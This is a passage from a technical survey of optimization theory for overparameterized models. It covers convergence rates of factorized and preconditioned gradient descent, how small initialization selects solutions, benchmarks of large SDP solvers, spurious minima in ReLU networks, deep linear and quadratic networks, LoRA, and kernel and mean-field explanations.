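Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing*, proved a rate for this regularised loss with noisy measurements. Let X* have d₁ rows and d₂ columns, let σ₁ and σᵣ be its largest and smallest nonzero singular values, and let κ = σ₁/σᵣ. After t steps, the largest singular value of UVᵀ − X* is at most a constant times the larger of

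1/(ηt + 1/σᵣ) and κσ√((d₁ + d₂)/m)

where σ is the noise level. The search must start close to a balanced true factor, the step size can be at most of order 1/σ₁, and m must be at least of order κ²(d₁ + d₂)k², or more if the noise is large. When k = r*, the first term becomes exponentially small in t.

Their noiseless example shows that the 1/t rate is sharp. X* is a 2-by-2 matrix of rank 1, the factors have two columns, and each step changes the error e to e(1 − ηe)². With step size η = 0.1, an error that starts at 0.1 is still about 0.0005 after 10,000 steps. The slowdown matters less with noisy data, because extra steps stop helping once the 1/t term has shrunk to the size of the noise term. If the noise term is 0.01, this takes on the order of 100/η steps.

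### Preconditioned gradient descent

Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang restore the linear rate for YYᵀ by multiplying the gradient by a small matrix:

Y ← Y − η∇f(Y)(YᵀY + τI)⁻¹

Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient ∇f(Y), which has d rows and k columns.
2. Form the k-by-k matrix YᵀY. Its eigenvalues are the squared lengths of the columns of Y after a rotation that makes them perpendicular.
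3. Set the damping τ to ‖∇f(Y)(YᵀY)^(−1/2)‖, which estimates the current error ‖YYᵀ − X*‖.
4. Multiply the gradient by the inverse of YᵀY + τI and take the step.

The inverse compensates for short columns. If one of the perpendicular columns has length s, its part of the gradient is proportional to s, and moving it changes X in proportion to s as well. Ordinary gradient descent therefore removes only a fraction of order s² of the corresponding error per step. The inverse divides this part of the gradient by s², which cancels that factor. On x⁴, for example, the gradient is 4x³, and dividing it by x² leaves 4x, so each step multiplies x by 1 − 4η.

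The damping prevents the step from becoming too long. An earlier method, ScaledGD, uses τ = 0, which works well when k = r* but erratically when k > r*. If the error is e, the undamped step for a column of length s is of order e/s. X also changes by the square of that step, which can be much larger than e when s is tiny. If τ is of order e, the square is at most of order e. A much larger τ would bring back the slow behaviour of ordinary gradient descent. On the quartic the error is x², and τ = x² gives x ← (1 − 2η)x. With η = 0.1, the loss reaches 10⁻¹² in 31 steps, compared with 1.25 million for ordinary gradient descent.

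Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang proved that this method reduces the excess loss by a constant factor per step if Y starts close enough to the optimum. Their proof assumes that φ has an L-Lipschitz gradient, curvature of at least μ > 0 along matrices of rank at most 2k, and a positive semidefinite minimiser of rank at most k. The reduction per step does not depend on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of X*, whereas ordinary gradient descent slows down in proportion to κ even when k = r*. They cite real data where κ is as high as 10⁸. Their bound on the number of steps grows as (L/μ)⁴, compared with L/μ for ordinary gradient descent, but in their experiments the two methods depended on L/μ in the same way.

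Each iteration takes about dk² operations to form YᵀY and about k³ to compute the inverse. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, that is about a million operations for YᵀY and a thousand for the inverse. In a test with d = k = 4 and r* = 2, ordinary gradient descent slowed to a sublinear rate, ScaledGD behaved erratically, and the damped method converged linearly.

The theorem covers only convergence near the optimum. From an arbitrary start, Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang first keep τ fixed and add random jumps, as Jin and colleagues did for ordinary gradient descent, then switch to the adaptive τ near the optimum. The fixed-τ stage still requires a quantitative form of the benign landscape condition. *Preconditioned subgradient method for composite optimization* (2025) extends fast local convergence to over-parameterised problems with non-smooth losses.

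### Certifying the result

A search that ends with a nearly rank-deficient factor can prove that its answer is nearly optimal, even if the landscape has spurious minima. Suppose the gradient at Y has length at most ε₁, no curvature is below −ε₂, and the smallest eigenvalue of YᵀY is at most ε₃. Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang show that the excess loss is then at most

½‖Y‖ε₁ + ½Rε₂ + 2LRε₃

where R is the trace of X*. This is an approximate version of the lemma on rank-deficient factors. If ‖Y‖, R and L are all 1 and each tolerance is 10⁻⁶, the excess loss is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. The check requires k > r* and an upper bound on R. At a spurious second-order critical point, the smallest eigenvalue of YᵀY cannot be close to zero, so the same number also exposes a trap.

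The certificate makes fast convergence more important. When the excess loss is ½με², the smallest eigenvalue of YᵀY can still be as large as ε. Certifying an accuracy of about 10⁻⁶ can therefore require an actual excess loss of about 10⁻¹², which took 1.25 million ordinary steps to reach on the quartic.

The Riemannian staircase avoids some of this slowdown by keeping the factor narrow during the search and widening it only for the check. But Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang note that in real data the eigenvalues of X* often decay slowly, for example as 1/i. The last useful column is then short, and ordinary gradient descent slows down almost as much as it would with a spare column.

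### How the starting point selects a solution

With few measurements, many factors can have zero loss, and a landscape theorem cannot tell which one gradient descent will reach. Suppose d = k = 2, the true matrix is X* = diag(1, 0), and the only measurement is X₁₁ = 1. The loss is

f(Y) = ¼(‖y₁‖² − 1)²

where y₁ is the first row of Y. Since k = d, the landscape is benign. The second row y₂ does not affect the loss, so gradient descent never changes it. If y₂ starts with length 0.01, the final X has X₂₂ = 0.0001 and an off-diagonal entry of at most 0.01, which is close to X*. If it starts with length 3, then X₂₂ = 9. Both runs end at a global minimum.

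A small start also helps in realistic problems, through the order in which gradient descent learns directions. Take the sensing loss ¼‖𝒜(YYᵀ) − b‖². While Y is small, YYᵀ is negligible and each step is approximately

Y ← (I + ηM)Y, where M = Σbᵢ Aᵢ

This is power iteration on M. Under restricted isometry, M resembles X*, with r* large eigenvalues and the rest small. Suppose M's eigenvalues include 1, 0.5 and a spurious 0.05, η is 0.1, and all directions of Y start at size 0.001. The first direction reaches order 1 after about 72 steps and the second after about 135. By then the spurious direction has only doubled to 0.002, so it adds about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to X. Its growth slows further as the first two directions fit the data.

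The factorisation is essential here. Gradient descent on X would add to each direction in proportion to its eigenvalue, so the spurious direction would grow to about a tenth of the size of the second one. In the simulations in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2019), descent on X with projection onto the positive semidefinite matrices generalised less well than descent on the factor.

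Li, Ma and Zhang (2018) proved that gradient descent on a square factor, started close to zero, recovers X* from about dr*² Gaussian measurements, up to logarithmic factors. *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (Stöger and Soltanolkotabi, 2021) extended this to every width above r*. The table gives the conditions up to constants, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of X*, and X* is scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is 1.

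| | Li, Ma and Zhang | Stöger and Soltanolkotabi |
|---|---|---|
| Width | k = d | any k > r* |
| Start | α times an orthogonal matrix | α times a Gaussian matrix |
| Restricted isometry at rank | 4r* | 2r* + 1 |
| Largest δ | 1/(κ³√r* log²d) | 1/(κ²√r*) |
| Largest step size | δ | 1/κ² |
| Squared error | α√d/κ² | proportional to α^(21/8) |

Both theorems need restricted isometry only at ranks up to a small multiple of r*, whatever the width k, because YYᵀ stays close to a low-rank matrix throughout training. McRae and Zhang's landscape theorem needs it at rank k + r*, which is impossible when k = d and m < d(d + 1)/2.

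Li, Ma and Zhang allow α up to order 1/d, or δκ√r* if that is smaller, whereas Stöger and Soltanolkotabi require α to be exponentially small in κ. At k = d and κ = 4, their bound contains a factor of 8⁻²⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻²². But the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of 1/α, so a smaller α adds little time.

Li, Ma and Zhang's guarantee holds from about step κ log(d/α)/η to step 1/(η√(dκα)). For d = 100, κ = 1 and α = 10⁻¹⁰, this is roughly step 28/η to step 10,000/η. They conclude that early stopping is unnecessary when the initialisation is small enough.

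Stöger and Soltanolkotabi divide training into three phases. The columns of Y first align with the leading eigenvectors of M, then grow away from the saddles near zero, and finally X converges to X* up to an error set by α. A wider factor shortens the first phase because a random start with more columns covers more of the relevant directions. Extra width can therefore speed up the start of training but slow its end. The slowdown matters less when α is small, since a spare direction of size 0.001 contributes only 10⁻⁶ to X even if it never shrinks.

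For quadratic networks trained with d hidden units, Li, Ma and Zhang proved recovery from about dr*⁵κ⁶ Gaussian inputs, up to logarithmic factors. They had to modify gradient descent because measurements of the form xxᵀ do not satisfy restricted isometry.

The order of learning also depends on the algorithm. For the two-factor squared loss, Kang and colleagues compared gradient descent with an idealised Muon optimiser on a target with singular values 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7. Gradient descent learned the largest values first. Under Muon, all five grew at nearly the same rate, so the smallest reached its target first. Their factors were no wider than the target's rank, so the experiment does not show which solution Muon would reach if the factors had extra columns.

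### How fast large SDP solvers are

Aguirre and colleagues' solver, HALLaR+, combines an augmented Lagrangian with a staircase-like test for adding columns. Aguirre and colleagues proved that it reaches accuracy ε within O(1/ε²) eigenvector computations, up to logarithmic factors, if optimal primal and dual solutions exist and the set of optimal X is bounded. This bound does not require a benign landscape.

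The table shows some of their results on one graphics processor, at a relative accuracy of 10⁻⁵. The stable set problems use Lovász's SDP relaxation.

| Problem | Matrix size d | Constraints m | Final rank | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable set, Hamming graph | 8.4 million | 97 million | 2 | 44 |
| Matrix completion | 2 million | 261 million | 3 | 31 |
| Stable set, graph G81 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 2 | 49 |
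| Stable set, graph G58 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 127 | 381 |
| Stable set, graph G1 | 800 | 19,000 | 101 | 47 |

Matrix size is a poor predictor of running time. The graph with 800 vertices took slightly longer than the one with 8.4 million, and the smaller graph's solution had a much higher rank. cuLoRADS took 4,124 seconds on the completion problem. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* describes cuLoRADS as starting with an augmented Lagrangian method and switching to another algorithm near the optimum.

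Relaxations of the quadratic assignment problem, in which facilities are placed at locations at the lowest total cost, need wide factors. At d = 10,000 and m = 10,100, HALLaR+ finished in 175 seconds with rank 141, the largest rank that the Barvinok-Pataki bound allows, while the interior-point solver CSDP did not reach the target accuracy of 10⁻⁴. At d = 3,600, CSDP reached that accuracy in 6,653 seconds, and HALLaR+ took 31 seconds.

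CARDAL, a solver by Li and colleagues, starts with about 2 ln m columns. This is about 25 columns for a Max-Cut problem with 305,892 vertices, while the generic landscape theorem requires about 780. CARDAL solved this problem in 7.4 seconds on one graphics processor and 2.1 on four, but only to a loose tolerance that allows a relative gap of up to 1 per cent between the primal and dual objectives.

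On a standard collection of 75 sparse SDPs, with a one-hour limit per problem, CARDAL met the benchmark's accuracy test on 65 and cuLoRADS on 56. The commercial interior-point solvers COPT and MOSEK met it on 70 and 66, and COPT was also the fastest on average. On a relaxation of a vehicle-landing problem with about 870,000 constraints, CARDAL took 132 seconds on four GPUs, while MOSEK took 2,401 seconds on a CPU. With twice as many constraints, CARDAL took 224 seconds and MOSEK did not finish within an hour.

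High accuracy remains difficult for the factorised solvers. In Aguirre and colleagues' tests at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, on problems from the same benchmark site, HALLaR+ solved 27 problems within an hour, cuLoRADS 15 and CARDAL 14. The hardware and stopping rules differ from those in CARDAL's own tests, and the set of problems may too, so the stricter tolerance may explain only part of the drop from 65.

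## Do the results extend to other activations and to deeper networks?

The results extend only in part. Every guarantee so far requires the outputs (or the cost and constraints of an SDP) to be linear in X = YYᵀ, and the loss to be convex in X. The lemma on rank-deficient factors also uses the rotation symmetry of Y, which lets us rotate a rank-deficient Y until one of its columns is zero. Other activations, extra layers and low-rank fine-tuning each remove at least one of these properties.

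### ReLU units have no rotation symmetry

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(z, 0), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs. The network here sums k ReLUs, with all output weights equal to 1, and is trained on labels from a teacher network of the same kind. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the data are unlimited, and the loss L is half the average squared error.

Part of the spare-column argument survives. Let r(x) be the student's output minus the teacher's, and let g(u) be the average of r(x)·max(u·x, 0). If one unit has zero weights, g(u) is the slope of the loss as that unit grows in the direction u. Lengthening a nonzero unit wⱼ changes the loss at a rate proportional to g(wⱼ), so at a critical point every g(wⱼ) is zero. The average of r times the student's output is then zero too. Since the teacher's output is the student's output minus r, summing over the teacher's weight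 vectors gives

g(v₁) + g(v₂) + … = −(average of r²) = −2L

If the loss L is positive, g is negative in at least one teacher direction, and the zero unit can grow in that direction and lower the loss. So every local minimum with a zero unit is global.

With square activations, rotating the columns turns a spare unit into a zero unit, but ReLU networks lack this symmetry. Suppose a ReLU unit w splits into αw and (1 − α)w, which leaves the output unchanged, and the two parts then move by tu and −tu. The first-order changes cancel, as they do with squares. With squares, the t² term is proportional to the average of r(x)(u·x)² over all inputs, so if no u makes it negative, X is optimal. With ReLU, only inputs at the hinge w·x = 0, where the unit switches on, contribute to the t² term, so it can be positive for every u while the network has large errors on other inputs.

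### How often gradient descent gets stuck

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that non-global local minima exist when the teacher has 6 to 20 units with perpendicular weight vectors of length one and the student has the same width. Their proof starts from a point that gradient descent found. A computer then verifies, without rounding errors, that the gradient there is tiny, the curvature is positive in every direction, and the third derivatives are bounded. Together, these properties imply that there is a local minimum very close to that point, and its loss is too high for it to be global.

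They also ran gradient descent 1,000 times at each size. The table shows how often it ended in a verified spurious minimum.

| Teacher units | Student of equal width | Student with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra units, they found no spurious minima for students of up to 20 units.

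The local minimum found for six units shows how gradient descent can get stuck. Five student units nearly match five of the teacher's, while the sixth points roughly opposite to the remaining teacher unit v₁. Since max(z, 0) = |z|/2 + z/2, a unit pointing the opposite way still matches the |z|/2 term and gets only the linear term wrong. The other five units compensate for this error, each with a component of about 0.31 along v₁. The student vectors therefore sum to 0.94 along v₁ and 1.01 along each of the other five teacher directions, close to the teacher's sum of 1 in all six. Turning the sixth unit round would upset this balance, so the loss rises at first.

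### Why one extra unit helps, and when it does not

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explained part of the improvement. They showed that if a student no wider than the teacher is at a non-global minimum, and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to no more than the number of teacher units, then it has at least one unit whose split, as above, turns the minimum into a saddle. They did not prove that every such minimum meets the length condition, but all those they found did, in 500 runs at each size they tested from 6 to 100 units. At each of the minima they found, splitting any one of the units created a saddle.

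The theorem covers only copies of old minima, and wider networks can also have new ones. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, sorted the minima by how many student units point away from the teacher's. For a teacher with 17 units, gradient flow from 10,000 random starts reached the global minimum in 13 per cent of runs with 17 student units, 59 per cent with 18 and 99.6 per cent with 19. One extra unit eliminated the minima with a single reversed unit, but 11 per cent of runs still ended with three reversed units. In the paper's comparison of training methods, the corresponding figures for gradient descent are 13, 64 and 78 per cent, so the size of the gain from the second extra unit is uncertain.

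For some teachers, no student width removes every spurious minimum. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs and three teacher units of equal strength, at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. At every student width of three or more, the loss has a spurious local minimum with positive output weights. In the wider students, the spare units are copies of one of the three. The copies can merge without changing the loss, which frees a unit that, by the argument above, can then grow in a direction that lowers the loss. But gradient descent does not follow paths of constant loss, so it can still stop at the minimum.

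Zimmermann and colleagues remove these traps by adding a linear skip connection, a trainable term b·x that goes straight from input to output. The skip term absorbs the linear part of every unit, and |z| is the same for w and −w, so a reversed unit no longer does any harm. If the teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane and its output weights are positive, every local minimum with non-negative output weights has zero loss once the student is at least as wide as the teacher. They proved this in the proof assistant Lean and conjecture that the weight vectors need not lie in a plane. The result describes the loss landscape with unlimited data and does not show that gradient descent converges.

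With a finite training set, each choice of which units are active on which examples defines a region of weight space. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis of these regions from *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (2023) to weight decay. They show that spurious minima are a negligible fraction of all local minima when the number of units k is at least of order min(mᵈ, 2ᵐ). For m = 100 examples with d = 10 inputs, this is about 10²⁰ units, whereas a quadratic network with weight decay needs 10.

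### Which activations allow traps at any width

Venturi and colleagues show that a network with trainable output weights has no spurious valleys once k, the number of hidden units, reaches the dimension of the space of functions that those units can span. The hidden weights can then be chosen so that the units span the whole space, and fitting the output weights is a convex problem.

The functions that hidden units can compute span a finite-dimensional space if the activation is polynomial. With 100 inputs, the dimension is 171,700 for cubic activations and 5,050 for quadratic ones. In the quadratic case, the eigendecomposition lowers the width needed to rule out spurious valleys to 100. For any other continuous activation, the dimension is infinite. If the activation is also non-negative and does not grow too fast, as with ReLU and the sigmoid, some data distribution creates arbitrarily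 deep spurious valleys at every width.

The answer is different for a finite training set, because functions on m points span at most m dimensions. There are then no spurious valleys when k ≥ m, for any continuous activation. Venturi and colleagues warn that this argument leaves out the geometry that matters for new data.

ReLU networks can also get stuck at non-global minima caused by dead units, which output zero on the whole input interval and so receive no gradient. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2021) classifies every critical point for networks with one input and a straight-line target on an interval. It shows that ReLU networks of every width have such minima, and no other non-global minima. At these minima the network outputs a constant, which gives an error of 1/12 for the target x on [0, 1]. Every unit must be dead at once, so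 random starts reach these minima less often as the width grows. Networks with quadratic activations or leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative z, have no such minima.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has no activation function and computes W_L⋯W₂W₁x, where each Wᵢ is a trainable matrix. The output is linear in the product of the matrices, so a convex loss is convex in that product. Kawaguchi proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) that every local minimum of the squared loss is global at any depth. Venturi and colleagues also proved that there are no spurious valleys, at any depth or layer widths.

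For square matrices, the proof that every local minimum is global is short. Let X = W₂W₁ at a local minimum, and let G = ∇φ(X). If W₁ is invertible, the condition GW₁ᵀ = 0 gives G = 0, so X is optimal. If not, some w ≠ 0 satisfies wᵀW₁ = 0, and replacing W₂ by W₂ + tuwᵀ leaves X unchanged for every u. For small nonzero t, the new point has the same loss and is also a local minimum, so its gradient is zero as well. Subtracting the gradients with respect to W₁ at the two points gives wuᵀG = 0 for every u, so G = 0. Repeating this step factor by factor extends the proof to longer products.

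This argument requires a local minimum, not just a second-order critical point, and the difference matters with three or more factors. The non-strict saddle of (xyz − 1)² at the origin, from the section on loss landscapes, is a second-order critical point but not a local minimum, because along x = y = z = t the loss is (1 − t³)², which falls as t increases from 0. The theorems on strict saddles do not cover this saddle.

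In this example, gradient flow still avoids the origin from almost every starting point. It keeps x² − y² and y² − z² constant, so it can reach the origin only from points where x, y and z have the same absolute value, and these have zero volume. Escaping from near the origin is slow, however. With step size 0.1 and all factors starting at 0.001, gradient descent takes about 38 steps to reach order one on (xy − 1)² and about 5,000 on (xyz − 1)². Small starting weights help to select low-rank solutions, but they slow training much more in deeper products.

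### Weight decay on three or more layers

Weight decay on a deep product removes convexity in X. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, study

‖M − W_L⋯W₁‖² + (λ/L)(‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²)

For a given product X, the smallest possible penalty is λ times the sum of the singular values of X, each raised to the power 2/L. With two factors (L = 2), the sum is the nuclear norm, which is convex. With three (L = 3), the power is 2/3 and the penalty is not convex. Even so, Kamber and Parhi prove that the best product is unique for every target M outside a set of measure zero.

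The penalty also creates a bad local minimum. When L = 3 and the factors are single numbers, the loss near the origin is approximately m² − 2mxyz + (λ/3)(x² + y² + z²), where m is now the target number. For any λ > 0, the curvature at the origin is positive in every direction, so the origin is a local minimum. By Kamber and Parhi's formula, it is a global minimum only if |m| is at most about 0.88λ^(3/4), which is 0.16 for λ = 0.1. With this λ and a target of 1, the origin is therefore a spurious minimum. Gradient descent with small steps from x = y = z = 0.03 shrinks all three factors to zero and ends with a loss of 1, although the global minimum is about 0.1. This problem does not arise with two factors, because the origin is then a strict saddle whenever zero is not the best product.

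Kamber and Parhi also report a 2025 theorem by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one in the previous section). It gives the exact condition on the penalties under which every critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle. Under that condition, gradient descent avoids the saddles but may still stop at a spurious minimum like this one.

### Deep quadratic networks

If a second layer squares the outputs of the first, the network computes sums of terms such as (xᵀXⱼx)², where Xⱼ is a matrix that the first layer represents. The output is no longer linear in these matrices, so the lemma does not apply. With L quadratic layers, the output is a polynomial of degree 2ᴸ in the inputs.

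Kazemipour and colleagues recover a guarantee by adding a trainable linear layer after each quadratic layer and extending their large orthogonality penalty, γ‖QQᵀ − I‖², to every layer's weights Q. The penalty keeps Q full rank. Their proof sketch uses induction on depth. With enough units, the first quadratic layer supplies every product of two inputs, so the next layer acts like a one-layer quadratic network on those products.

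Their informal theorem states that all critical points of the penalised loss are global minima. This cannot hold literally, since Q = 0 is always a critical point, even when it is not a global minimum, and the proof sketch relies on a suitable starting point. The theory also requires a large width. In their experiments with two quadratic layers, it required d² units between the layers, which is 121 for d = 11 and about 615,000 for images of 28 by 28 pixels. Training reached the global minimum with far fewer units, which the theory does not explain.

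### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large pretrained model by freezing a weight matrix W₀ and training only a correction UVᵀ, where U and V have k columns each. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and k = 16, this cuts the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to 131,000.

If the model's output were linear in W₀ + UVᵀ and the loss convex, this would be matrix sensing with two factors and a shifted target. In a language model, the output depends on the adapted matrix through many nonlinear layers, so the loss is not convex in that matrix. The curvature half of the lemma still applies. Let φ(W) be the loss as a function of the full matrix W = W₀ + UVᵀ, and suppose some unit vector w satisfies Uw = 0 and Vw = 0. Moving U by tawᵀ and V by tbwᵀ changes W by exactly t²abᵀ, so the curvature in this direction is 2aᵀ∇φ(W)b. At a second-order critical point, the curvature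 cannot be negative. Since replacing b by −b flips its sign, it must be zero for all a and b, and therefore ∇φ(W) = 0.

Any second-order critical point of LoRA at which the two factors share a spare column is therefore also a critical point of full fine-tuning. However, full fine-tuning may have bad critical points, and a trained adapter is not guaranteed to have a spare column.

The two-factor convergence theorems in earlier sections, by Kang and colleagues and by Chen, Zhang and Zhang, apply to a single matrix under a squared loss, so they do not cover LoRA in a language model.

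### Kernel and mean-field explanations

Two other theories explain why wide networks train well, and each restores convexity by a different route.

The neural tangent kernel replaces the network by its linear approximation around the starting weights. The loss is then convex in the change of weights, and training amounts to regression on features that the starting weights fix. For a factor Y = Y₀ + D, the approximation is

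X ≈ Y₀Y₀ᵀ + Y₀Dᵀ + DY₀ᵀ

which omits DDᵀ, the very term that the spare-column argument depends on. If Y₀ has rank d, some D produces any symmetric X, so k = d units are enough to reach a global minimum of the approximate loss. But this model does not benefit from low rank. For d = 100 it needs 5,050 examples to determine X, about twice as many as the factor needs with vanishing weight decay when the teacher has rank 20.

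For ReLU networks, the kernel approach needs very wide layers. Safran and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot explain why one or two extra units help so much. They also cite a proof that it cannot explain how even a single ReLU unit is learned unless the width is exponential in d. Venturi and colleagues show that, if the target is regular enough, training only the output weights on top of random hidden weights still brings the loss within about 1/k of the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. They note that training all the weights usually does better in practice at the same width.

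Feature learning, in which the hidden weights move substantially, typically happens when the starting weights are small. Boursier and colleagues found that their landscape result is mainly relevant for large starting weights. With small starting weights, training can still end at a spurious minimum even though such minima are rare.

Mean-field theory still allows the network to learn features. It describes the hidden layer as a distribution of units over weight space. The network's output is linear in that distribution and the loss is convex in it, which restores the two properties that the matrix proofs use. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved in 2018 that if the gradient flow of an infinitely wide network converges and the starting distribution covers every direction, the limit is a global minimum.

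At finite width, the distribution consists of k points, and the set of such distributions is not convex. Quadratic networks avoid this problem because their output depends on the distribution only through the d-by-d matrix X, which d units can always represent when their output weights have the right signs. With ReLU, the output depends on how the units spread over all directions, and no finite number of units can reproduce the output of every distribution. The three-unit teacher's minimum can persist at every width without contradicting the theorem because the student's units at that minimum point in only three directions. A random start with very many units has some near every direction, including those in which the loss falls.

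Huang and colleagues observe that the theory gives little guidance on how wide a network must be. In their experiments, 19 units, two more than the teacher had, were enough for most initialisations.
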